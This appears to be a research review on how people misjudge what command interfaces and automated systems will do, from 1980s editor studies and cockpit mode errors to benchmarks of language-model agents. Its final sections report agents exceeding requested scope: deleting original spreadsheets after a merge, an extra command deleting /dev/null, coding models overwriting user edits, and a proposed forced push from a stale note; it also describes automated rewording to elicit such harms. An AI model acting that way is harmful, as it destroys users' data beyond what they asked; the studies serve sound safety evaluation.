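| Some experience | 63% | 43% | 6.9% | 18% |
| Experts | 84% | 74% | 5.6% | 9.9% |

Users at every level of experience did better with English commands than with symbolic ones, and Embley and Nagy thought the experiment had shown conclusively that the surface form of commands matters. Experience mattered too, since experts using symbols completed more corrections than intermediate users did in English. Beginners using English typed invalid commands about as often as experts using symbols.

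"Invalid" here means malformed or meaningless. A command that changed the wrong text could still be valid, as `rm paper *` would be by this measure. Damage did lower two other scores. For completion, the experimenters subtracted wrong changes from right ones. For efficiency, they subtracted the number of commands that made the text worse from the number that improved it, then divided by the total number of commands. Efficiency averaged 51% in English and 40% in symbols. These scores don't show how often people damaged the text, because 100 commands would score 51% for efficiency if 51 helped and none did harm, but also if 60 helped and 9 did harm.

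In *Natural command names and initial learning*, Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell (1983) found that natural command names hardly helped beginners learn text editing. They first asked typists who had never used a computer to write instructions telling "someone else" how to correct a sample text. The typists' words varied greatly, and neither their words nor their ideas about editing matched existing text editing programs. In a second study, typists with no computer experience spent two hours learning small editing systems whose command names differed in how often people had used them in the first study. The more common names made little difference, but learning became much easier when operations that needed different syntax also had different names.

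The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ledgard and colleagues changed the whole form of the commands, while Landauer and colleagues changed mainly the names. The second change may have been even smaller, since Cohen (1986), in *(Re:)^50 Use of ``vi'' for business office word-processing*, recalled that the typists entered the same one-letter commands throughout and that only the word attached to each letter varied. Cohen worked at AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs, but was writing from memory in an online discussion and was unsure of another detail. If he was right, the experiment provides little evidence about typing commands in full English.

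Natural names can also blur distinctions that the machine makes. Folley (1982), in *The Development and Validation of a User's Model for Interactive Text Editing*, describes what seems to be an early report of the same research. In it, "omit" was a popular instruction both for removing a word and for removing a line, though an editor may need a different command for each. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report, explains that beginners easily confuse such names with one another, which can cancel out the benefit of familiarity.

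Familiar language therefore helps when it replaces arbitrary symbols, but less so when one phrase covers several operations. "Get rid of these files" could mean moving them to the recycle bin, deleting them permanently or only taking them out of a project. Unlike a command language, a plain-language command interface does not require the user to learn the difference. The user can remain unaware of it, and the language model has to choose.

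People may also like an interface that doesn't help them work better. Embley and Nagy describe an experiment by Walther and O'Neil with two versions of an editor. One required every command in full, while the other accepted abbreviations, extra spaces and omitted details. People using the flexible version made more syntax errors but finished sooner, except for beginners, who worked faster with the strict version. The original paper didn't include the figures. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design* (Good, 1981) describes related work by Walther in which the one clear result was that users found the flexible system "friendlier".

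### Different words for the same thing

Furnas and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five fields of computer use. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, cites their finding that two people had between a 7% and 18% chance of producing the same term for the same command. For removing a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit", "destroy", "lose", "change" or "trash".

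Designers tried to solve this by accepting synonyms, but even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%. Synonyms also created ambiguity. In a system with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. Experience doesn't seem to remove the disagreement either. Folley describes a study by Jackson and Tschirgi in which novices and experts named operations they had just seen on a screen, with very little agreement within either group.

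Language models have largely solved the synonym problem, since they recognise all nine of those words and many more. But a system that accepts more words also has to decide more often which operation a word refers to. *Natural Shell* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016), for example, describes an assistant that used fixed rules to turn English into shell commands and treated "remove", "delete", "take away" and "move away" as synonyms. If someone asked it to move away last year's reports, expecting to find them in another folder, it could have deleted them. A language model would probably interpret that phrase correctly from the rest of the sentence, but "clear out" and "clean up" remain ambiguous even in context.

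People disagree less about what to call things as they talk to each other. Brennan and Clark found that people in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time, but partners who kept discussing an object settled on one name for it. Brennan says the shared name reflects a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way.

People adopt a computer's words as well. In two further experiments, Brennan and colleagues had users question a database through a simulated language interface that sometimes replaced the user's word with another. For example, if a user asked which college someone attended, the interface might use the word "school" in its answer. When it made the substitution without comment, people adopted the new word at the next opportunity 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. When it first asked whether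 by "college" they meant "school", they adopted the new word 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking.

If a user asks an agent to clear out some old projects and it replies that it will archive them, the user may well say "archive" from then on without knowing whether the agent will keep the originals. Brennan did not assume that people adopt a computer's words for the same reason they adopt a human partner's. Another researcher had suggested that people adopt a computer's words to avoid errors, because they expect the system to be inflexible.

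### Knowing what is behind the panel

Choosing the right word doesn't help much if the user has the wrong idea of what the machine will do. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether understanding a device helps people operate it. They asked 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half learned the procedures by rote. The others first learned that the panel controlled a phaser bank, a weapon on the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram in which energy flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers, and had to pass a quiz on it. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults.

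The people who knew about the phasers learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group. Over ten procedures this saved them about 760 seconds, but learning the diagram had taken 1,141 seconds, so their total training time was still longer. The benefit lasted at least a week, when they responded correctly 79% of the time, against 71% for the rote group. Some procedures deliberately included needless steps, and the phaser group took the available shortcuts 48% of the time, against 16% for the rote group.

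Most of the phaser group's advantage came from a few procedures. When one accumulator had failed but the other still worked, the rote group needed 390 and 380 seconds to learn the two procedures, while the phaser group needed 183 and 137. On seven of the ten procedures, the groups' training times did not differ reliably. When the phasers themselves were broken, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week later, only 11% of the phaser group and 21% of the rote group dealt with this fault correctly.

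Knowing the mechanism also made people in the phaser group more likely to conclude, without pressing the button to check, that the device couldn't fire. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors but only 5% of the rote group's. People who have a plausible theory of how a machine works may skip a test that would show the theory is wrong.

In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five who knew about the phasers got the light to flash after 7.4 actions on average, using a method that required at least seven. Four of the other five found a method that required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. In the first round of faults, the phaser group needed about 9 actions per fault and the rote group 23. By the last round, both needed about 8. Trial and error eventually worked because a wrong button did no harm, but someone experimenting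 with delete commands might lose data on the first wrong attempt.

Kieras and Bovair argued that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets people infer what to do, and that the knowledge can be quite shallow. Almost anyone can make a phone call without understanding the telephone network, and their participants never learned how a phaser produces a beam. By the same reasoning, a non-expert using an agent doesn't need to learn the options of `find`. It may help more to know a few facts, for example that `rm` bypasses the recycle bin and that deleting a file from a synchronised folder also deletes its synchronised copies.

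In 1983, Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran found a simpler pattern with a calculator that uses reverse Polish notation, in which the user enters the numbers before the operation. The calculator keeps the waiting numbers in a stack, with the newest on top. Everyone learned the steps for ordinary calculations, but only some learned about the stack. Knowing about the stack made little difference on routine problems but helped on unfamiliar ones. The phaser results are more mixed, because the diagram also helped people learn the first normal procedure and did not help with some of the faults. But both experiments suggest that people can do without a model of the machine until something unusual happens.

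Users of an agent may find it hard to tell that something unusual has happened. A participant at the phaser panel could see that the light hadn't flashed, but a request to tidy a folder reads the same whether the folder is ordinary or a link to the only copy of someone's accounts.

Experience doesn't reliably correct a wrong model either. Mayer and Bayman (1981), in *Psychology of calculator languages*, asked students to predict what a calculator would display. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, the students were all used to calculators, but they disagreed about when a calculator works out its answer. Some thought it calculated when they pressed a number, others when they pressed an operation such as plus, and others only when they pressed equals. The report also describes a student who concluded that the plus and equals keys did nothing, because pressing them didn't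 visibly change the display. Such beliefs can persist for years if the answers usually come out right.

### Noticing the mode

Users also need to know which mode the system is in. In describing the word processor Etude, Good quotes advice from the 1970s that the more modes a command language has, the more mistakes users will make by forgetting which one they are in. Etude therefore had no separate mode for inserting text. But Good admits that most design advice of the time rested on experience or gut feeling, and calls it folklore.

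In 1992, Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested ways to prevent mode errors. They used a text editor with one mode for typing text and another for commands, and counted how often people tried to type text in command mode or give commands in text mode. In one experiment, people changed modes with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, and with or without a signal on the screen. Both the signal and the pedal reduced errors, but the pedal reduced them more. Another experiment compared a pedal that people had to hold down with one that stayed down after a single press. Holding the pedal down prevented more errors, which suggests that people keep track of a mode better when they have to maintain it themselves.

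Many agents have modes like this, such as the Claude Code settings that determine whether it asks before editing a file. A setting that stays on until the user changes it is like the pedal that stays down. Someone who turned off the prompts in the morning might type a half-formed idea in the afternoon, expecting the agent to ask before editing anything. The pedal experiments didn't involve agents, so this is an analogy, but pilots make similar errors with automated flight controls, even though the displays show the mode.

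The person who sees a signal also has to understand it. In the phaser quiz, people often gave wrong answers about what two of the indicator lights meant. They also tried the second accumulator even though a light on the panel in front of them should have stopped them.

Modes are easy to show because a pedal or a light can convey a single fact. The state of a disk consists of thousands of facts, and a signal that the agent may act without asking doesn't show that a folder contains hidden files. Etude addressed part of this problem by highlighting the text that an erase command would remove and waiting for the user to confirm, unless the deletion was small. This works for a paragraph on a screen but is harder for 45 files in several folders, some of which the user has never seen.

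### From fixed commands to language models

The recent experiments by Zheng and colleagues and in *Knowledge Markers* are useful evidence on whether people check and understand what AI produces, but neither counted destructive errors or asked people to predict which files a command would delete. The editor experiments came slightly closer to counting destructive errors, since their scores subtracted harmful changes. None of these experiments shows how often non-experts destroy data through a language model.

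The findings about people's vocabulary should still apply, because they concern people, not software. The benefit of English over symbols matters less now that users don't have to get the syntax of either right. A language model produces far fewer malformed commands than a beginner did in 1980, so more of the remaining danger lies in valid commands with the wrong scope, which the count of invalid commands did not include.

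A language model can also negotiate over meaning, which Brennan thought most systems of the 1990s couldn't do. It can ask whether "clear out" means move or delete, instead of relying on a list of 20 synonyms. The database experiments suggest that the wording of such a question matters, because people readily adopt a system's words. For example, a user may say yes to "Should I archive these?" without knowing where the archive is.

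The biggest difference is that the old devices were consistent. The same switch on the phaser panel always did the same thing, so people could learn a procedure by rote and still use it a week later. An agent may turn the same sentence into different commands on different days, or in two folders on the same day. A user who has typed "clean up this folder" ten times without trouble has learned less than someone who has used one command ten times. But the machine still follows fixed rules, and `rm` deletes a file the same way whoever wrote the command. What a user learns about files and backups should stay true longer than what they learn about how the agent interprets requests.

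People may also be less careful with plain language than they were with typed commands. Embley and Nagy predicted, but did not show, that users would hesitate more over commands "where a mistake might be disastrous", since typists slow down when they notice too many errors. With plain language, users may not know there is anything to hesitate over, because they type the same "tidy up my downloads" whether the agent will move the files or delete them.

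Trial and error is still a good way to learn, provided mistakes do no lasting harm. When visitors to an Etude demonstration asked what would happen if they tried something, Good and his colleagues could try it and then press the undo key. People could similarly learn what an agent does with their requests by trying them first on a copy of the folder.

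## What aviation research found about automation surprises

Cockpits are the best-studied case of people giving brief instructions to a system that then acts by itself. One reason is that researchers can safely put one pilot after another in the same awkward situation in a flight simulator. Another is that airliners carry recorders, and after a crash official investigators may spend almost two years working out what the crew believed, while nobody investigates a lost folder that thoroughly.

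A pilot can dial in an altitude or heading for the autopilot to reach, or type a whole route into the flight management system, the computers and controls that can fly it from take-off to landing. The system changes modes when the pilot selects a new one, but also when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed is about to become unsafe.

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator didn't expect, or doesn't do something they expected. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what such a system does. This is harder than avoiding mode errors in a text editor, which changed mode only when the user typed something, because a cockpit system can change mode without any action by the pilot. Earl Wiener, who had surveyed pilots earlier, said the questions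 they asked most often in automated cockpits were what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

### What pilots reported

The NASA report by Sarter and Woods combines a survey published in 1992 with early versions of a simulator study published in 1994 and a synthesis published in 1995. For the survey, they sent questionnaires to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents averaged 944 hours on that aircraft and 7,714 hours in total. Two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole.

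In one reported incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied, but didn't change the cruising altitude stored in the flight management system, so the computer kept following its instructions with one of them out of date. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, it flew on, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. Once they had started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

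Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. For instance, if a climb or descent pushed the airspeed out of its permitted range, the system switched from holding a fixed vertical speed to protecting the airspeed. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply. In 54 reports, the computer had rejected a pilot's entry because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which needed different formats. Users of agents face a similar problem when an update changes the default, as when Claude Code began to classify most actions instead of asking about them.

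Sarter also observed ten crews in 15 simulator sessions while they learned to fly the 737-300. They learned the standard procedures quickly, and in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a take-off but be unable to use that knowledge when the take-off had to be aborted.

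### What the simulator showed

The next study tested whether pilots understood the system as well as they thought. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced, averaging 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were about to finish their training for the 737-300. Sarter and Woods designed the trip around the difficulties found in the survey and the training sessions. They recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

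Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in rarer situations. Before take-off, each pilot explained how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the engines towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the system, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

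When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode after it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, only three pilots could name all three ways, and seven could name none. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off. A crew might need to leave this mode quickly to avoid another aircraft.

The experimenters also cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made the guidance marks disappear from the display. Some pilots were looking straight at the display but took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing information is a poor way to signal a fault.

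Five of the six newer pilots, but only two of the 14 experienced ones, at least once entered a new target without switching on a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a colleague, who would understand that a new target is a request to fly there. Language models do infer such requests, so an agent seems more likely to cause the opposite surprise by acting on a remark that wasn't a request. For example, someone who remarks that the old reports folder is a mess may find that the agent has tidied it.

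Apart from this, the experienced pilots did clearly better on only three tasks. Most of the gaps remained after a thousand hours, and some pilots hadn't known about them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that the gaps persisted because pilots could get by with a few familiar methods, the situations that would have exposed a gap seldom arose, and the displays didn't explain much when such a situation did arise.

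The evidence that pilots overestimated their knowledge is only suggestive. It rests on remarks after the flight and on a comparison with the survey, which had different respondents. Because the experimenters chose situations they expected to be difficult, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights. The study does show that professionals can operate a system successfully for years while holding a wrong mental model of it. A non-expert whose agent has never deleted the wrong thing has even less reason to suspect that they misunderstand the agent.

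### When the same action has several effects

In their synthesis, Sarter and Woods argue that the traditional idea of a mode error is too narrow for systems that act on their own. A mode error on a simple device requires someone to do something wrong, but with an autopilot, failing to step in may be enough. They blame these errors on faulty mental models and on displays that don't make clear what the automation is doing. Each problem makes the other worse, because people can't correct a mental model without feedback.

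Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines idled and the autopilot ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. One of the three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. At other times, the same action only set a new target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so didn't expect the mode to change. The crew only discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

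One proposed remedy was to make the system block doubtful commands or query the pilot about them. Sarter and Woods pointed out that without information about the pilot's intentions, the system would query almost every command and interrupt at the wrong times.

### The same digits near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, another A320, flown by the French airline Air Inter, hit a mountain on its way into Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) centres on the aircraft's descent at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, which the crew did not correct.

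The autopilot had two modes for setting a descent, one by angle and the other by vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same small window. Vertical speed appeared in hundreds of feet per minute, so 3,300 became 33. A label showed which mode was on, but its letters were a third the size of the digits. While briefing the co-pilot, the captain had converted the slope on the chart into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

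| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent | about 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Angle of descent | 3.3 degrees | about 11 degrees |
| Time to lose 2,380 feet | about 3 minutes | about 43 seconds |

The last row is a simple division based on the aircraft's drop from 5,000 feet, where it started down, to 2,620 feet, where it hit the mountain. The real descent took longer, just under a minute, because the aircraft needed time to reach its full rate of descent.

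The instruments showed that something was wrong. The commission estimated that the vertical speed display turned amber about 40 seconds before impact, with its needle at the end of the scale. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had noticed that the aircraft was going too fast, but he didn't question why. He then remarked that they would have to watch the descent. The co-pilot was reporting on their alignment with the runway, which probably drew the captain's attention away again. The captain had flown the A320 for only 162 hours and the co-pilot for only 61. Air Inter hadn't fitted its A320s with a system to warn crews that they were about to hit the ground.

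The investigators were fairly sure what the autopilot did, but less sure why. No recorder stored the autopilot's mode, so they simulated the flight in each mode and concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode. They considered two explanations "quite probable". Either the crew thought they had selected the angle mode, or the captain knew the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but entered the briefed number out of habit. They rated an equipment fault "not very probable". *Airbus A320-111*, a later summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that the investigators considered the crew's mistake "highly probable", which is stronger than their own wording. The investigators couldn't show that the layout of the controls had caused the mistake, although they thought it made such mistakes more likely.

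The Commission of Investigation estimated from reported incidents that crews confused the modes, and failed to notice for some time, about once every 100,000 flying hours. It could estimate a rate because airlines count their flying hours. That rate implies about 14 cases in the 1.4 million hours A320s had flown by the end of 1992. The commission warned that estimates based on such reports are always likely to be too low.

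France's aviation authority warned airlines about the two modes almost immediately, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993). But the commission didn't think training would be enough, since something could always disrupt a crew's checks. Its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) called for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected value to also appear on the pilots' main flight display. After the accident, the manufacturer added the two missing zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as -3300.

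The change helps even a pilot who has forgotten which mode is on, because -3300 can't be an angle. A computer could similarly use "move to bin" and "erase" for two operations that many interfaces call "delete".

### Searching for the disagreement in advance

Designers can also look for such traps before anyone uses a system. In 2002, the computer scientist John Rushby published a method for this, and Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a closely related one at about the same time. Both methods use state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. One state machine describes the real system, and a second describes the user's mental model of it.

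Rushby used a program called a model checker to compare a model of the machine with a model of how the user thinks it works. The program applies the same events to both, in every possible order, and looks for a reachable point where they differ. When he tried this on part of an airliner's autopilot, the program found a surprise researchers already knew about, in which the aircraft flies through the altitude where the crew expect it to level off. Degani and Heymann also check whether the display shows users enough to tell apart the states that matter to them.

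A small example is a computer on which "delete" sometimes moves a file to a bin and sometimes erases it. The user thinks a file is always either in its folder or in the bin, and that deleting and restoring move it between the two. But the computer also has a setting that turns the bin on or off, and an administrator can change it without telling the user. When the bin is off, deleting a file erases it, although files already in the bin stay there and can still be restored.

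The search starts from row 1 and follows every event from every row it reaches.

| Row | User believes the file is | Machine state | Next events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the folder | in the folder, bin on | delete: row 2; change setting: row 3 |
| 2 | in the bin | in the bin, bin on | restore: row 1; change setting: row 4 |
| 3 | in the folder | in the folder, bin off | delete: row 5; change setting: row 1 |
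| 4 | in the bin | in the bin, bin off | restore: row 3; change setting: row 2 |
| 5 | in the bin | erased | none: the two disagree |

Only two events separate row 1 from row 5. The administrator turns the bin off, and the user deletes the file. A tester could delete and restore a file a thousand times with the bin on and never find the problem. Row 3 is the dangerous one because the user is still right about where the file is but wrong about what the next action will do, and nothing on the screen shows the mistake until the file is gone.

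One repair is to display the setting. If the user notices and understands it, their mental model gains a "bin off" state and they expect the deletion to be permanent, which removes the disagreement. Another is to make "delete" do nothing while the bin is off. The search would still find a disagreement, because a user who didn't notice that the command had done nothing would think the file was in the bin when it was still in the folder. But the file would be safe, so a designer has to judge which disagreements matter as well as find them.

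The harder problem is specifying the user's mental model. A model taken from the training manual fits pilots only if they remember the manual, and the simulator study suggests that many would not. Non-experts may never have read a manual. A designer could run the search with several plausible mental models, including one in which every deletion can be undone, but might still leave out the one a particular user has.

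### How far the comparison with agents goes

Problems in cockpits persisted as the technology became familiar. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that a 1996 FAA review found pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. In an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a working group on cockpit automation noted major improvements in design and training over the previous decade, but said incident reports suggested that crews still had difficulty.

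Unlike pilots, non-experts have had no training on the system, take no yearly tests, and usually have no second person checking what they do. Pilots have instruments that show altitude and speed continuously, whereas someone using an agent may see only a few lines of text about a folder they haven't opened. These differences suggest, but do not show, that non-experts would miss far more mode changes than pilots do.

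That may be true of any one surprise, but it doesn't follow that surprises cause more losses. A crew descending towards a mountain had less than a minute to notice the problem, while most deletions can be put off for a day. An agent can also explain a command when asked, whereas the autopilot at Strasbourg had no way to explain that -33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. Unlike a crash, a mistaken deletion can be undone if there is a good backup. The aviation studies are therefore much better evidence for how people lose track of a system that acts by itself than for how often users of agents will lose data.

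The comparison is weakest for modes. Engineers can list all of an aircraft's modes and the events that lead from one to another. Pilots can in principle learn the list, even if many don't. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because there is no limit to what a user may ask and the same sentence can produce different commands. The two-state-machine method therefore can't be used to predict what an agent will do with "clean up this folder".

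The search could still be useful for the part of the system that does follow fixed rules. A designer could leave the language model out of the table and assume it might issue any command it has permission to run. The search would then show which commands could leave the user with a false belief about their files, though not how likely the agent is to choose them. If the user believes that everything deleted goes to the bin, and the agent has permission to run `rm`, the search would find a disagreement in one step.

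## Tests of whether language models track the machine and the request

To carry out a request safely, an agent has to write a command that works, choose the scope the user meant, and know the machine's current state. A language model can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it can write a valid `find` command that deletes the wrong 45 files. Most tests measure only one of the three abilities.

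### Writing a command that works

Bash usually offers several ways to do a job, so researchers can't grade a command by comparing its text with a reference answer. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report how much disk space the current folder uses. Even their outputs differ, because only the second gives a unit, such as megabytes.

Westenfelder and colleagues therefore run the language model's command and the reference command in separate but identical containers, which are small isolated Linux systems. Software checks whether the two commands changed the same files and whether the files' contents match. A second language model then judges whether the commands' printed outputs answer the request equally well.

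GPT-4 judged whether the two commands in each of 600 pairs were equivalent, as half of the pairs were. It was right about 95% of them when the commands were run and it could compare the outputs, and 76% when it saw only the commands. The non-equivalent pairs were easy because each one combined commands for two different requests. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens wrote wrong commands that looked more like real mistakes, such as deleting every file in a folder instead of only the text files. A cheaper automatic method of comparing outputs made more errors on these commands. The paper didn't repeat the test with GPT-4 as the judge.

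In Westenfelder and colleagues' test of 300 requests, a 2024 version of GPT-4o did best, getting 74% correct. Jacobs and colleagues tested 22 open language models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They used the same requests, except for 12 that they couldn't score reliably, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, got 82% correct. The language models in current agents are far more capable, so both figures are now mainly of historical interest.

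A high score is weak evidence that a model avoids destructive errors. Earlier versions of the test tracked changes only in certain folders. Jacobs and colleagues point out that `ls;rm -rf /etc` would have received full marks for a request to list files, although it also deletes the folder that holds the system's settings. They now monitor most of the system, but not /dev, which contains files that represent devices. Westenfelder and colleagues had already seen a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, delete a file there. Asked to remove some empty folders, Llama wrote a correct command, then added a second one that deleted /dev/null, a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output. The extra command corrupted the test container, but the newer monitoring would not record the deletion.

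The scoring also treats very different mistakes alike. For a request that changes files, Jacobs and colleagues use this formula:

**score = 1 − erf(d)**

Here d is the number of changes made by only one of the two commands, and erf is the Gauss error function, which rises quickly from 0 towards 1. A perfect match scores 1, one discrepancy scores 0.16, and two score less than 0.01. If the user wants to delete ten files, a command that leaves one of them behind scores 0.16, and so does a command that deletes all ten plus an eleventh that the user needed. Only a score of 1 counts as a success, so both commands count equally as failures in the final percentage. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises adding and removing files equally, and suggest an extra penalty for changes to critical folders.

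A more basic limit, which better scoring wouldn't remove, is that two commands can be equivalent on one machine and not on another. If the test version of /logs held only 12 visible files ending in `.log`, the three commands compared earlier would all leave it empty, and the test would rate them as equivalent. In the 50-file version, they delete 12, 45 and 47 files.

### Choosing the scope the user meant

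A better test of scope uses requests that leave some details unspecified. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for ordinary requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage. These agents operate a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

The researchers started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of such agents. For each task, a language model suggested plausible harms and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely, without asking for them. This produced 361 starting versions. An agent carried out each reworded request, and another language model reviewed its actions for harm. If it found none, a language model revised the wording based on the attempt and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. Each new wording had to pass an automatic check that it was realistic and had a safe interpretation.

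Jones and colleagues counted harm only when it followed from a misjudgement of what the user wanted or would accept. They excluded slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, so the study tests judgement of scope more than skill. The harms included deletions, weakened security settings and leaked data. The table shows how many of the starting versions eventually led to harm when GPT-5 reworded them.

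| Agent | Operating system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. They didn't apply this filter to Opus, so the table doesn't show that the most capable of the three was also the most dangerous.

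The percentages are high partly because the researchers repeatedly reworded the requests. If every wording had an independent 15% chance of causing harm, at least one of ten would cause harm about 80% of the time. The breakdown of the Opus results implies that 29 of the 120 starting versions, or about a quarter, caused harm without further rewording, and a language model had designed even the starting versions to cause trouble. The automatic reviewer also raised false alarms. People checked a sample of the harms it reported and confirmed 79.5%. Only about 15% of the Opus runs ended in harm that the reviewer rated high or critical.

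The researchers also gave seven other agents 117 wordings that people had confirmed as harmful, without adapting them further. Each agent tried each wording three times, and 35% to 54% of the wordings caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. The problem therefore affects more than one company's language models, though newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 87 successful rewordings for Opus into groups. The largest group, with 31 (35.6%), asked for a tidy result, using phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version". Tidying was also the largest group for Haiku, with 100 of 437 (22.9%). In one example, the user wanted to merge two spreadsheets on the desktop into a new file, clean up the desktop and open the result. Opus merged the spreadsheets, then deleted both originals.

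"Clean up" requests made up 35.6% of the requests that caused harm. That doesn't show how often "clean up" causes harm, because nobody counted how often people say it and get what they want. Other kinds of requests also led to deletion. Six more of the Opus requests asked for a clean starting point before another step, such as copying files, and five asked the agent to make two locations match without specifying which copy was right. Including the "clean up" requests, 42 of the 87 requests mainly put existing files at risk.

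Deleting the two spreadsheets is a plausible reading of the request, since the merged file contained their data. But a user can remove an unwanted spreadsheet from the desktop in a moment, whereas a deleted original may be impossible to replace if the merge went wrong. An unsure agent could move the originals into a folder, which would also leave the desktop tidy. Jones and colleagues concluded that the agents did not reliably apply principles such as preserving data when a request did not state its limits.

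### Leaving the user's changes alone

OpenAI tests a narrower kind of scope error, in which a coding agent overwrites work it should have left alone. The testers plant user edits and other data in a project, and the agent has to finish its task without overwriting them. An agent could fail by restoring a file to the version it read earlier, which would erase an edit the user had made since then.

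OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, reproduces OpenAI's scores for five successive Codex language models, which rise from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex through 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76 to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of tasks in which the agent overwrote nothing it shouldn't have, failures fell from 34% to 12%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically for this problem, using simulated user edits that conflicted with the agent's work.

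The improvement did not continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the abilities and risks of the three versions released in July. Sol is the most capable and Luna is the cheapest.

| Language model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

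Sol's failure rate was 17%, about two fifths higher than GPT-5.5's 12%, though OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. One likely cause is that the earlier language models had received extra instructions to be careful, both in the test and in the released products. OpenAI wanted the agent to work more independently, so it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even without those instructions.

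An agent that never touched a file would score a perfect 1.00 for avoidance, so the stricter measure in the right-hand column matters. On that measure, Sol did no worse than GPT-5.5, but in more than half of the tasks it either overwrote something or failed to do the job properly. The tasks were meant to be challenging, so users should not expect failures this often in everyday work.

### Knowing what is on the machine now

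In OpenAI's test, an agent can make a mistake because the files have changed since it last read them. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, for instance about which folder holds test data, and they can make the same kind of mistake when a note goes out of date over days or weeks.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one wrong note. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 150 coding tasks, 125 that required an action and 25 that required the agent to stop. They ran each task with the relevant note correct, wrong or missing, and kept everything else the same. In one example, the note stated that a branch (a line of development in a shared project) was unprotected, although the project's rules now protected it. The agent relied on the note and proposed a forced update, which can overwrite other people's work with the agent's own version.

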